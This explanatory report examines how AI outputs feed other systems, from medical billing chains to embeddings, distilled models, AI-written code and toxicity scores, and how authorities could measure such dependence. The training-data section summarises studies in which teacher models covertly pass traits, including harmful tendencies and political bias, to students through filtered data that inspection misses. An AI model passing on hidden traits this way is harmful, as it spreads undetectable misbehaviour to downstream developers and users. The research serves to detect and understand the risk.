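# Identifying AI systems whose outputs feed many other systems

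## What it means for one AI system to feed others

An artificial intelligence (AI) system feeds another system when its output, such as a text, score, label or piece of code, becomes the other system's input. Much commercial software now works this way. A company that wants its product to summarise documents will usually rent a language model from one of the few firms that train them. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Other firms sell fraud scores or image labels that go straight into their customers' software. When one of these AI systems fails or changes, it can affect organisations that have never heard of it.

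For example, hospital billing in the United States can use three AI tools in a row. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from the audit agency of the US Congress, covers the start of the chain. An "AI scribe" records the conversation between patient and clinician during a visit and drafts a summary, which the clinician should review. A coding tool then goes through the record and picks the standard codes for diagnoses and services that make up the insurance claim. Tools that suggest codes to a human coder are already widespread, and newer ones can assign codes without one. The share of surveyed clinicians who use AI for documentation or coding rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2026.

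The claim then goes to an insurer, which may have AI of its own. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) summarised the answers of 93 health insurers to a survey by 16 states. Of the 76 that sell individual plans, 39 reported AI for detecting fraud by medical providers. The survey mostly grouped firms planning or exploring a use with firms already using it, so fewer may have working detectors. One practice insurers want to catch is upcoding, which means billing for a more serious condition or a more complex service than the case supports.

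The following case traces one patient through the chain. It is invented, but tools of each kind exist. A woman gives birth, loses some blood, and has a slightly low haemoglobin reading the next day. The language model inside the scribe used to write "haemoglobin slightly low", but after an update from its maker it writes "anaemia". The busy clinician signs the note. The coding tool, which has not changed, finds the word and proposes the code for anaemia after blood loss. US insurers mostly pay hospitals a set amount for each type of admission, and more for patients with complications, so this secondary diagnosis can move the admission into a higher payment tier. Across thousands of births, the hospital's bills go up. The insurer's fraud detector, trained on older claims, gives the hospital a worse score, and an investigator opens a file on the hospital. No tool has gone down or reported an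 error, and the investigator has no reason to think of the language model's maker, which is not mentioned in the claim or the insurer's contracts.

Real investigators have been in a similar position. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analysed three years of claims for Blue Cross and Blue Shield, a federation of US health insurers. In the hospitals where this anaemia code grew fastest, its share of maternity admissions rose from 4.0 to 12.3 percent, while transfusions, a common treatment, rose only from 0.8 to 1.2 percent. The analysts suspected AI scribes and coding tools, but to make the connection they relied on timing, surveys of hospitals, and press releases in which vendors announced their customers. One insurer checked patients' charts at a single hospital system and found that fewer than 20 percent of the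 maternity cases it audited met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis. Such an audit can show that a code is wrong, but not which model, if any, first put the word in the chart.

Researchers with less of a stake in the bills had the same trouble. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* used national claims data from all types of payer, but its analysts still had to choose their six health systems from public announcements about AI scribes. They too found a shift towards more expensive codes, but thought fuller notes were a more likely cause than fraud, and pointed out that billing rules had changed in 2021. They also argued that scribes leave a digital record that anyone could use to audit a claim, but GAO notes that some tools may not store the recordings and transcripts.

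Infobae's *Cómo los hospitales usan IA para diagnosticar* (2026) reports that the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association puts the extra cost to its plans at $942 million between 2023 and 2025, and that hospitals reject this reading and say their patients are older and sicker. Hospitals also object to insurers' use of automation they cannot inspect. According to the American Hospital Association (2026), some commercial insurers use automated edits to cut payments without reviewing the medical documentation. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, give the example of the insurer Cigna, which in October 2025 began automatically lowering many claims for complex visits by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one. The insurer's decision reaches the hospital as a smaller payment, and the hospital may then adjust its own tools.

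### Models, systems and the organisations behind them

A model is a large set of numbers, fixed during training, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. A system is the model together with everything that makes it usable. For the scribe, that includes the recording app, the instructions on what a clinical note should contain, and the screen on which the clinician corrects the draft. One model can be part of hundreds of systems. The EU's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. Many models are narrower, such as a fraud detector that only gives each claim a number, but they can feed other systems too.

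Programs usually communicate through an application programming interface (API), an agreed format in which one program sends a request and another returns an answer, with no person needed on either side. AJMC (2026), a journal of managed care, describes teams that use the API of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to build applications that summarise patient charts or handle hospital discharges. Outputs also reach other systems as stored data, training labels, and text that a person pastes from one window into another.

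A provider is an organisation that makes a model or system available to others, and a deployer is one that uses a system in its own work. The same firm can have both roles. Fierce Healthcare reported that in 2023 Microsoft's subsidiary Nuance presented a scribe that combined its own speech technology with OpenAI's GPT-4 model. OpenAI provided the model, Nuance was OpenAI's customer and also the provider of the scribe, and a clinic that bought the scribe would be the deployer, under contract with Nuance.

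An upstream system is an AI system whose outputs another system uses as inputs, and the system that uses them is downstream. These terms describe a relation between two systems, so one system can be both. The coding tool is downstream of the scribe and upstream of the fraud detector, which is linked to the language model only indirectly, through the notes and the codes. *Downstream AI products benefit (and suffer) from access to upstream AI* (Cen, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the terms to divide the whole market into layers: general-purpose models and large datasets are upstream, products that people use directly are downstream, and components such as a résumé summariser inside a hiring tool are "midstream". These layers are useful for questions about competition and prices, but less useful for tracing a fault, because a small scoring tool that would never count as upstream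 in the market sense may still supply a number that several other systems act on.

A model version is one release of a model, with its own fixed set of numbers. Providers replace versions often, and a product can keep its name while the model beneath it changes. In *Early Access Impact Results from OpenAI's GPT-5.5*, Asawa, Sanders and Gupta (2026) describe how their company Abridge, which sells an AI scribe to hospitals, tried the model on note generation before OpenAI announced it, so it could test the model before deciding whether to use it. The insurers that later receive codes from those notes get no such preview, and makers of downstream products don't always get one either. Cen and colleagues wrote in 2023 that providers often updated their models unexpectedly or without documentation, that developers had to adapt their products afterwards, and that providers withdrew some models altogether.

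### Many users and many dependent systems

An AI system can have many users without feeding many other systems. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people a week bring health questions to the chatbot. A wrong answer can do real harm to the person who reads it, but that person can doubt the answer, ask a doctor or close the window. If the chatbot went offline for a day, these people would have to look elsewhere, but their waiting alone would not deprive any other software of an input.

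The reverse case, a system with few direct users that feeds many others, is harder to notice. Suppose a scribe company serves 20,000 clinicians who each see 15 patients a day, and sends every visit through a single API account. The model's provider has one customer, and no patient or clinician types questions to the model, so a count of its direct users would be zero. Yet 300,000 of its notes go into medical records each day, and from there into coding tools, insurers' detectors and other systems that use those records. A hospital coding tool that works without human coders is a similar case on a smaller scale, because hardly anyone uses it directly but every insurer the hospital bills receives its output.

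One company, and sometimes one model, can serve both people and other systems. OpenAI offers ChatGPT to the public, a version for clinical teams, and an API for developers. A single total for the company, or for a model's name, would not separate the people who read answers from the programs that act on them. The distinction also affects what a provider can do about a fault. An on-screen warning may help someone reading an answer about a lab result, but it doesn't help a coding tool that takes in a clinical note without the warning and has no judgement to apply to it.

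The number of systems that depend on a model is also distinct from how strongly they depend on it. A model may feed a hundred systems that could each switch to another model in an afternoon, or a single payment system that cannot run without it.

### Why authorities want to identify such systems

When one AI system feeds many others, a fault in it can appear in many places at once. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts with advisers from over 30 countries, says that a few models, mostly from the United States and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. A fault in one of these models can spread to all the applications that depend on it, so the report treats this reliance as a source of "single points of failure", meaning parts whose breakdown also takes down everything that relies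 on them. The report adds that separately developed models may share weaknesses because they seem to process information in similar ways. The passage does not give the number of applications that depend on each model, which is the figure an authority would need first.

The two scribe companies show why such a count is hard to make from outside. Nuance's scribe used an OpenAI model in 2023, and Abridge tested one in 2026. The product names don't show which model each scribe uses, so a hospital that kept both in case one failed could lose both at once if they happened to be using the same model.

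A further reason is that nobody sees the whole chain. The model's provider knows its API customers, the scribe company knows its hospitals, each hospital knows its own tools, and the insurer has the codes. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about whole economies. When one model serves many sectors, developers and regulators struggle to follow all its applications, and so to test it thoroughly before release. Fixing the model after release is also awkward, because it disrupts operations that rely on it. More disclosure would help at particular links. Dai and colleagues suggest that policymakers and large health systems could require transparency about which parts of a note AI has drafted. This would help the coder, but it would help the insurer only if the claim included the information.

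Existing rules were mostly written for other purposes, and they tend to pick out systems by capability or use. Some use the computing power that went into training a model as a stand-in for its capability. Bengio and colleagues doubt how long this will work, because developers can now improve a model by using more computation when it answers. Training computation is also a poor guide to how much other systems depend on a model. The insurers' survey counted generalised linear models among its AI models. These are a long-established statistical technique that needs very little computing power, but a fraud score from one can decide what happens to a claim as surely as a score from a much larger model.

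Rules based on how an AI system is used have a different gap. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*, from the health policy organisation KFF, surveys US protections for patients when AI helps decide whether an insurer will approve or pay for care. KFF notes that patients, providers and insurers all use AI in that process. A rule on claims review applies to the tool that reviews the claim. It may not cover the language model that drafted the note several steps earlier, even though that model's wording affected what the reviewing tool received. Some EU rules count users, and financial supervisors can single out critical suppliers, which comes closer to addressing the problem.

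An authority that wanted to name the AI systems on which many others rely would have to answer four questions. The first is what counts as dependence. If the language model vanished tomorrow, the insurer's detector would still produce scores, but they might be worse, and it is not obvious whether that is enough to count. The second is how to find dependence when the evidence is in private contracts and in software that outsiders cannot inspect. The third is what the dependence puts at risk. A hospital loses money if it goes a day without billing codes, whereas a day without the notes themselves could affect treatment. The fourth is what should trigger oversight, which could be the number of downstream systems, the harm if they failed, the difficulty of switching to another supplier, or some combination of these.

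## How outputs reach other systems

An AI system's output can reach another system by five routes. An application can query the model each time it runs, or read an answer stored earlier. A developer can train a new model on the output, or install software the model wrote. A system can also act on the model's judgment, such as a score that decides whether a comment appears on a website. The routes differ in how much the upstream provider can see and in what remains after the provider switches its system off. Many products use several routes.

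### Live calls

In a live call, an application sends a request to a model and waits for the answer before it continues. The AI scribe in the billing example works this way, because every visit needs a new note. The request contains the input and usually some instructions, and the answer comes back as text or numbers. If no answer comes, the application cannot finish its task.

Providers retire models regularly. Google Cloud, the part of Google that rents out computing and AI models, typically sets a retirement date when it releases a stable model version. It stops giving new users access a month before that date, and after the date nobody can use the model. In *404 Not Found error for embedding-001 and text-embedding-004 via v1beta API*, a thread on a Google developer forum, developers asked whether Google had retired two models that their programs could no longer find. The reply confirmed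 that it had and recommended a newer model. Google had set the dates well in advance, and its *Gemini Embedding now generally available in the Gemini API* listed August 14, 2025 for one model and January 14, 2026 for the other.

A notice like that goes to the provider's direct customers, who may not be the people running the software. Drupal, a free program for building websites, has an add-on that connects sites to Google's models. A user, intrafusion, asked the add-on's developers to remove one of the two models, which was the default. The developers changed the default, but only for new installations. The owner of an older site may never have chosen a model, and so would have no reason to follow Google's announcements.

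The provider can see every live call and the account it comes from, but one account can cover several applications. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, offers a Google model through its own service, with an option for zero data retention. In such an arrangement, the provider may see one large customer and none of the applications behind it. Even when an application has its own account with the provider, the provider sees its requests but not what it does with the answers.

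When the provider switches the model off, new requests fail at once. Live calls are therefore the easiest kind of dependence to notice, because the application reports an error and someone has to fix it. Answers the model has already given stay wherever the application saved them.

### Stored outputs

AlphaFold is an AI system from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Finding a shape in the laboratory takes a lot of work, and even predicting one can take hours of computing. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute, therefore publish predictions in a free database, where looking one up takes seconds. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes* list 241,070,489 structures in version 6. According to EMBL, the institute's parent organisation, more than three million people in over 190 countries have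 used the database.

Much of the use of AlphaFold's predictions is by other software. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bordin, 2026) describes the predictions as part of major databases, visualisation platforms and analysis pipelines, which can fetch them in bulk or through an API. An analysis run today may rely on a structure that AlphaFold predicted years ago, and it does not need AlphaFold itself to be available. The database's hosts can count downloads from their own servers but cannot track the copies that other institutions make and pass on.

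Stored predictions also go out of date because scientists keep discovering proteins and correcting known sequences, and the database does not update automatically, as *AlphaSync Brings Continuous Updates to Global Protein Structure Predictions* (AZoLifeSciences, 2025) explains. Between versions 4 and 6, the maintainers removed 39.3 million entries, about 18 percent of version 4, and changed another 276,539, but anyone who copied version 4 and hasn't updated it still has the old entries.

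Other people can repair some of this because AlphaFold's code is public. *AlphaSync*, from St. Jude, a US children's research hospital, recomputes structures when sequences change in UniProt, the main public catalogue of proteins. Its March 2026 update brought 286 new and updated structures for 241 proteins. But AlphaSync also depends on the AlphaFold Database, and it still listed the October 2022 version among its sources. Since October 2026 the AlphaFold Database has also included notes on individual parts of proteins, which a second AI model extracted from scientific papers. A pipeline that uses both the notes and the structures depends on two upstream systems.

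If Google DeepMind abandoned AlphaFold tomorrow, the existing predictions would be exactly as accurate as they are today. This is not true of every stored output. An embedding is a list of numbers that encodes the meaning of a text, image or other item. Google's *Embeddings*, the company's guide for developers, gives 3,072 numbers as the default length. A search system stores an embedding for every document. When someone types a query, the same model turns the query into an embedding, and the system returns the documents whose lists are most similar to it. A common measure is cosine similarity:

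cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are their lengths as arrows in space. The result runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The comparison works only if both lists come from the same model or compatible models. Each model learns its own arrangement of meanings, so the fiftieth number in one model's list is unrelated to the fiftieth number in another's.

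The stored lists are therefore useful for search only while the model can still process new queries. *AI In Production*, by the GDELT Project, which analyses news from around the world, describes a hypothetical organisation that has spent $10 million on embeddings for 100 billion documents when the provider retires the model. The embeddings are then "effectively useless" for search, because nothing can convert a new query into a matching list. The organisation could still group its existing documents by similarity, but it couldn't add new ones. If it had used the model to translate its archive instead, people could still read the translations.

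GitLab, a company whose platform hosts software projects, faced this problem in 2025, when Google discontinued a model that GitLab used for search. Under the plan in GitLab's *Vertex text embedding model discontinuation on May 14, 2025*, engineers would first test whether their stored embeddings still worked with queries from the newer model, and regenerate them if not. They would store the new embeddings next to the old ones, switch the search over once the new set was complete, and then clear the old set. In *text-multilingual-embedding-002*, on Google Cloud's forum, a customer posting as geco1235 asked about the same problem and learned that a new model version means processing the entire text database again. However, Google told users of one experimental model that they could move to the finished version and keep their embeddings.

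For a small archive the cost is low. Vercel lists one of Google's embedding models at $0.15 per million tokens, the word fragments that models process. At that price, a million clinical notes of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $150 to embed. The organisation needs to have kept the original texts, and to finish before the retirement date if it wants to avoid interrupting its search.

### Training data

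Developers often train a new model, called the student, on answers from another model, called the teacher. This method is known as distillation. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a standard step in building language models. One use is to make a smaller model from a large, expensive one. The student's developers need the teacher only while they collect the data. After that, the student runs on its own, with what it learned from the teacher stored in its weights.

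A model trained on another model's outputs may learn things that are not visible in the data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in work later published in *Nature*. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats part of it. The researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls, and then ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format. A "student", which is a copy of the same base model without the trait, then trains on the remaining sequences. As a control, another student trains on sequences from a model that never had the instruction. The researchers then ask both students neutral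 questions, such as what their favourite animal is. The student of the owl-loving teacher names owls more often, although the sequences it trained on contained only numbers. Cloud and colleagues found similar effects when the training data was computer code or written-out reasoning, and when the teacher had harmful tendencies instead of harmless preferences.

The original work relied mainly on OpenAI models, and OpenAI no longer offers the service that let outsiders train them. The Zurich researchers therefore used three models that anyone can download, with 10,000 sequences for each student. They confirmed the effect for animals in Alibaba's Qwen model, although with dogs, elephants and tigers the student named the animal less often than the control did. They also tested politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, Qwen named Trump in about 78 percent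 of its answers, against 0.06 percent for the control. Google's Gemma showed a weaker effect and Mistral's Ministral almost none. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to separate a biased teacher's sequences from the control's, and it did barely better than guessing, so a developer who inspected the data would probably have found nothing wrong.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) doubted that the effect was robust. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, they traced it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that takes less computation because it keeps the model's original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. When they trained the whole model instead, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the student's standing instructions. In one test, a student named wolves in 50.4 percent of answers when those instructions were the same in training and testing,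 but in 12.9 percent when the researchers removed them for the test. The untrained model named wolves in 8.9 percent of answers.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes the conclusion about LoRA. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for adapters of every size. Feng and colleagues tuned it separately for each one. With 25,800 sequences from a teacher that loved cats, a student trained with the smallest adapter named cats 87 percent of the time, while one given full training did so 3 percent of the time. With 500,000 sequences, full training passed on the preference strongly too. The effect therefore also occurs without LoRA, but full training needs far more data to show it. The same generated data can be harmless to one developer and not to another, and a provider that looked only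 at the data could not tell which developers it would affect.

Cloud and colleagues concluded that transfer through numbers requires the teacher and student to share a base model. Feng and colleagues later found weak transfer between different base models. Dong and colleagues instructed a Qwen teacher to claim each of five identities, such as GPT, and trained a Gemma student on its output after removing all the names. With enough data, the student ranked the teacher's claimed identity highest in all five cases. They concluded that using a different model may weaken transfer but is not a reliable safeguard. Transfer is still strongest when the teacher and student share a base model. This is probably common, because many companies adapt copies of the same few downloadable models, so two models can share a base even if their owners have never dealt with each other.

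A teacher model can pass a preference to a student model through paraphrased text as well as through numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano on a teacher's paraphrases of unrelated text. The student of a teacher with a preference for dolphins chose dolphins in 53.1 percent of answers, compared with 34.0 percent for the student of a neutral teacher. The researchers found no clear effect for owls, and earlier attempts with dogs and flies had failed.

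The trait can also be dangerous. Dong and colleagues instructed a teacher to be evil, collected only numbers from it, and asked its students 300 questions. Other AI models judged 2.0 percent of the control student's answers unsafe, compared with 10.7 percent for a student trained on 10,000 examples and 33.7 percent for one trained on 40,000. A developer who first tested a small sample of the data would therefore have underestimated the problem. In all these experiments, the researchers deliberately put the trait into the teacher, and they mostly used small models. The results show that hidden traits can spread this way, but not how often they do so in commercial training.

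The upstream provider has a partial view at best. It sees the requests when a developer generates training data through its API, although they can look like ordinary use, but it sees nothing when a developer downloads a dataset that somebody else generated. Switching off the teacher does not change the student, which keeps its traits unless someone trains it further or replaces it. Withdrawing the teacher would also make it harder to find out where a trait came from.

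### Code

Software that a model has written can run on machines that never contact the model. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, and other developers build their tools on it. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's model Claude to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner. According to Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the original had 535,496 lines and the translation took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude running at the busiest times. Two more copies reviewed each piece of code before it went in. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year.

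The new version passed all of Bun's existing tests before Sumner merged it into the main codebase, but the team later found and fixed 19 cases where something that used to work had broken. One came from a line of code that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust. Zig always runs it, but Rust leaves it out of finished versions, so a feature that updates web pages during development worked in the team's test versions but failed for some users. In another, a placeholder value Claude had left in the code cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. A developer whose project crashed for this reason would have seen what looked like an ordinary bug in Bun.

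Bun's command-line tool has more than 22 million downloads a month, though the Rust version was still a preview release in July 2026. Anthropic has nevertheless included the Rust version in Claude Code, its tool for programmers, since June 17, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, confirmed that it was included by searching the Claude Code program installed on his own computer. He found an unreleased Bun version number and the names of 563 Rust files, and concluded that the Rust version was running on millions of devices.

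Anthropic could trace this code unusually well because it made the model, owned Bun and shipped Claude Code. A provider normally sees only the session in which its model writes the code, not where people install it. Published software may not record which model wrote which lines, so users can't always find out.

The Bun port was also nearly a test of what happens when a model is switched off. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that US export controls had made the model behind the port unavailable when Gergely met Sumner in San Francisco. Installed copies of Bun run without the model, so an interruption like this doesn't affect them. Maintenance depends more on the model. The team's automatic bug finder sends bugs to Claude, which proposes fixes for people to review, and this would stop without a model. Sumner argues that the translation was so close that anyone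 who understood the old code can understand the new code, so people could take over the repairs. Claude Code contains the code that Claude wrote and also queries Claude live. Only the live queries would fail if Anthropic switched the models off.

### Judgments

Applications usually get a judgment by live call and use it to decide what happens to something else. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, is a well-documented example. A program sends it a short text and receives a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity", which Jigsaw defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The customer chooses a threshold and decides what to do with text that scores above it, such as hiding a comment or sending it to a moderator.

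By February 2021, Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day (Jigsaw, 2021). Its customers included the New York Times and Vox Media. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 research papers that used or studied it. Researchers used its scores to study online discussion in 50 papers, to evaluate language models in 61, and to remove toxic text from language models' training data in 29. Perspective could therefore influence both what a language model learned and how safe it appeared when tested. Hartmann and colleagues report that it flagged African-American English and LGBTQ+ content too often. Filtering with it removed too much of this writing from the training data, and later testing with the same tool could not reveal the loss.

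The scores also changed while the service kept running. Jigsaw retrained the model, often with good reason, since insults and slang change, but did not let customers stay on a fixed version. Hartmann and colleagues cite researchers who rescored a widely used collection of texts with a later version. About 10,000 texts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic texts by 49 percent. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark, although the models had not changed.

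Jigsaw is closing the service. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day, less than four weeks away as of early December. Jigsaw stopped taking new access requests in February and is not offering direct help with moving to another tool. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate product of this kind.

After that date every live request will fail, and publishers that still use the service will need a substitute. But comments that a website blocked will mostly stay blocked, and language models will still lack the text that Perspective filtered out. Researchers will no longer be able to repeat a measurement or check an old score. To preserve some of this ability, Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets.

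Some substitutes will carry on its influence. Detoxify, the most common open alternative, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is also free, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI can change the model without changing the name customers use to access it. A publisher that switches to it could still face unannounced changes in its scores.

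General-purpose language models increasingly do this kind of work too. Dong and colleagues used language models to judge their student models' answers. People who rated the same answers found somewhat more of them unsafe, 38.0 percent against 33.7 percent for the students with the most data. If a judge's maker updated it halfway through a study, the students could seem to become safer or more dangerous without having changed.

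Jigsaw could see the texts that customers sent and knew who had applied for access. It could not directly see a publisher's threshold or what the publisher did with a comment after receiving the score. It also could not track scores that researchers copied into datasets for others to use. The table below compares the five routes by what the provider can see and what lasts after the system is gone.

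| Route | What the upstream provider can see | What remains after switch-off |
|---|---|---|
| Live calls | Each request and the account that sent it, though one account may stand for many applications | Answers that the application saved; new requests fail at once |
| Stored outputs | Requests and downloads from its own servers, but not later copies | All the stored data. Protein structures stay usable but go out of date, while embeddings no longer work for new searches |
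| Training data | Requests that generate the data, if they go through its API; nothing if developers reuse a published dataset | Everything the new model learned, for as long as anyone runs it |
| Code | The session in which the model writes the code, but rarely where people install it | All the installed software, without the model's help in maintaining it |
| Judgments | The items it scores, but usually not the customer's threshold or decision | Past decisions, labels and filtered datasets, which nobody can check by scoring the items again |

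## Defining and measuring dependence

Before an authority can count the systems that depend on an AI system, it has to decide what counts as one AI system. The unit could be a single model version, a family of related models, the finished system built around a model, the provider that sells it, or the cloud service whose computers it runs on. The choice of unit changes the totals and can change which entry ranks first.

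Suppose provider X offers three versions of its language model, with four applications built on each, and provider Y offers one version with five applications. Both providers rent computers from the same cloud company. An authority that counts by version ranks Y's model first, with five dependent applications against four for each of X's versions. If it counts by provider, X ranks first with twelve. If it counts by cloud service, all seventeen applications depend on the cloud company, which may not train models itself.

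*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) records, for example, that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, uses OpenAI's models through a licence with Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. An error in a model could reach every company that uses it, whichever cloud service they go through, while a dispute over the Azure licence would affect ByteDance but not OpenAI's direct customers.

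Each unit suits certain failures. A silent change, in which a model keeps answering normally but behaves differently, often arrives with a new version, so an authority needs to know which systems use that version. A flaw in the training data may affect a whole family of models. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) traces the ancestry of families instead of single models, because developers often release several sizes of a model together after a shared development process. The finished system is a better unit when the fault lies in the instructions or filters around the model, or when a scribe company replaces the model but its hospitals keep the same product. If a provider goes bankrupt or comes under export controls, all its models may disappear together. A fire in a data centre affects everything running there, whoever made it.

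The term "provider" also needs a definition. Cen and colleagues point out that people disagree on whether Google DeepMind is separate from Google, or Google from its parent company, Alphabet. They merged all three in their rankings. Keeping them separate would have split Google's links among several names.

An authority can avoid some of these problems by recording the model version, which is the smallest unit, along with its system, provider and cloud service. It can later add versions up into a provider total, but it cannot split a total recorded only by provider into versions.

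### Counting dependents

A dependency graph has a point for each system and an arrow from each system to every system that uses its outputs. In the billing example, arrows run from the language model to the scribe, from the scribe to the coding tool, and from the coding tool to the insurer's fraud detector. Cen and colleagues, who use points for organisations, define a point's "descendants" as all the points that can be reached from it by following the arrows.

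The simplest measure is the number of direct dependents, which is the number of arrows that leave a system. The total number of dependents also includes indirect ones, each counted once even if several paths lead to it. An authority can weight each dependent by its criticality, meaning the harm that follows if the function it supports stops or goes wrong, or count only the dependents that could not switch to another supplier in time.

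These measures can give very different rankings. Suppose upstream system A feeds six applications that draft marketing text. B feeds two systems, and one of them, a credit-scoring service, feeds 40 lenders. C feeds three hospitals that have no alternative, while all the dependents of A and B could switch within a week. In the weighted count, each hospital scores 10 in one version and 20 in the other, and every other dependent scores 1.

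| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct dependents | **6** | 2 | 3 |
| All dependents | 6 | **42** | 3 |
| Weighted by criticality, hospital = 10 | 6 | **42** | 30 |
| Weighted by criticality, hospital = 20 | 6 | 42 | **60** |
| Dependents with no substitute | 0 | 0 | **3** |

B has the fewest direct dependents but the most in total. Its provider has two customers and may not know that the lenders exist. On the weighted count, C overtakes B once a hospital counts for more than 14 of the other dependents (3 × 14 = 42). The graph cannot show whether a hospital should count for that much. Somebody has to judge how bad it is for a hospital to lose this function compared with a lender being unable to score an application.

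C also shows that a system with few connections can pose a serious risk. It has only three, but its failure would leave three hospitals without a tool they cannot replace. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that AI systems with few connections to other systems probably pose less severe risks. That is reasonable for failures that spread from one system to the next, but C's failure would be serious even if it did not spread.

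A count of dependents that have no substitute must specify how long they have to switch. A hospital that needs three months to install and check a new tool can switch within a year but not overnight. GitLab could replace its retired embedding model, but its engineers first had to check whether the old embeddings still worked. An authority that asks suppliers whether customers "can switch" will get an optimistic answer unless it specifies a number of days.

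These measures do not include the number of users, which an EU study proposes counting, or a share of a whole sector, for which EU financial law has thresholds of 10 percent. Later sections cover both.

### Centrality

Network researchers also use centrality measures, which score each point by its position in the graph. Degree is the number of links a point has. Betweenness is how often a point lies on the shortest route between two others. PageRank, which Google's founders developed to rank web pages, gives a point a high score if other high-scoring points link to it.

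Cen and colleagues calculated degree, betweenness and PageRank for the organisations in their map, using reports from November 2022 to October 2026. Google ranked first on degree, with 1,345 links, and on betweenness. OpenAI ranked first on PageRank. The chip designer NVIDIA had the most organisations within two steps downstream, with 1,817.

Degree in this ranking counts links in both directions, so a company that buys from many suppliers scores as well as one that many customers rely on. To account for direction, Cen and colleagues also used SpringRank, which places each organisation on a scale from upstream to downstream. The chip manufacturer TSMC then ranked first. When they included only the supply of models, Together AI, which hosts models for other companies, scored highest, followed by Amazon and NVIDIA, and OpenAI was not among the top six. But SpringRank measures how far upstream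 a company is, and a company near the top may have few customers.

Measures based on shortest routes ignore the longer paths along which a fault can also spread. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) warns that such measures are hard to justify for the spread of losses between banks. Aldasoro and Angeloni (2013), in *Input-Output-based Measures of Systemic Importance*, give an example with five invented banks. Bank 5, a small local lender with 2 of the system's 25 units of assets, ranked first on betweenness, a shortest-route measure. But if it stopped all borrowing from and lending to the other banks, the system would shrink by about 5 percent, compared with 39 percent for Bank 2.

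### Adding up the paths

All the counts above treat an arrow as present or absent, but some systems stop when their upstream system fails, while others only work a little worse. A graph can show this difference if each arrow is labeled with the share of function the downstream system loses when the upstream system fails. Let W be the table of these shares, with a row for each upstream system and a column for each downstream one.

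Suppose B loses 0.5 of its function when A fails, C loses 0.8 when B fails, and C loses 0.1 when A fails. (These are new systems, unrelated to the A, B and C above.) C relies on A along two paths. The direct path costs C 0.1. On the other path, A's failure takes away half of B's function, and C loses 0.8 of that half, which is 0.4. C's total dependence on A is therefore

0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5

Somebody at C who looked only at the direct link would expect a fifth of the real loss. For a graph of any size, the general formula is

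total dependence = W + W² + W³ + …

W² holds the effects of all two-step paths. Its entry for A and C is the sum, over every system that could lie between them, of A's effect on that system times that system's effect on C. Likewise, W³ holds the effects of all three-step paths, and so on. In this example W³ is zero because no path has three steps. When the sum W + W² + W³ + … is finite, it equals (I − W)⁻¹ − I, where I is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so a computer doesn't have to follow the paths one by one.

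Indirect paths can change which system matters most. If an authority adds up only the direct losses each system causes, B ranks first with 0.8, and A has 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. With all paths included, A's failure causes losses of 0.5 at B and 0.5 at C, a total of 1.0, while B stays at 0.8.

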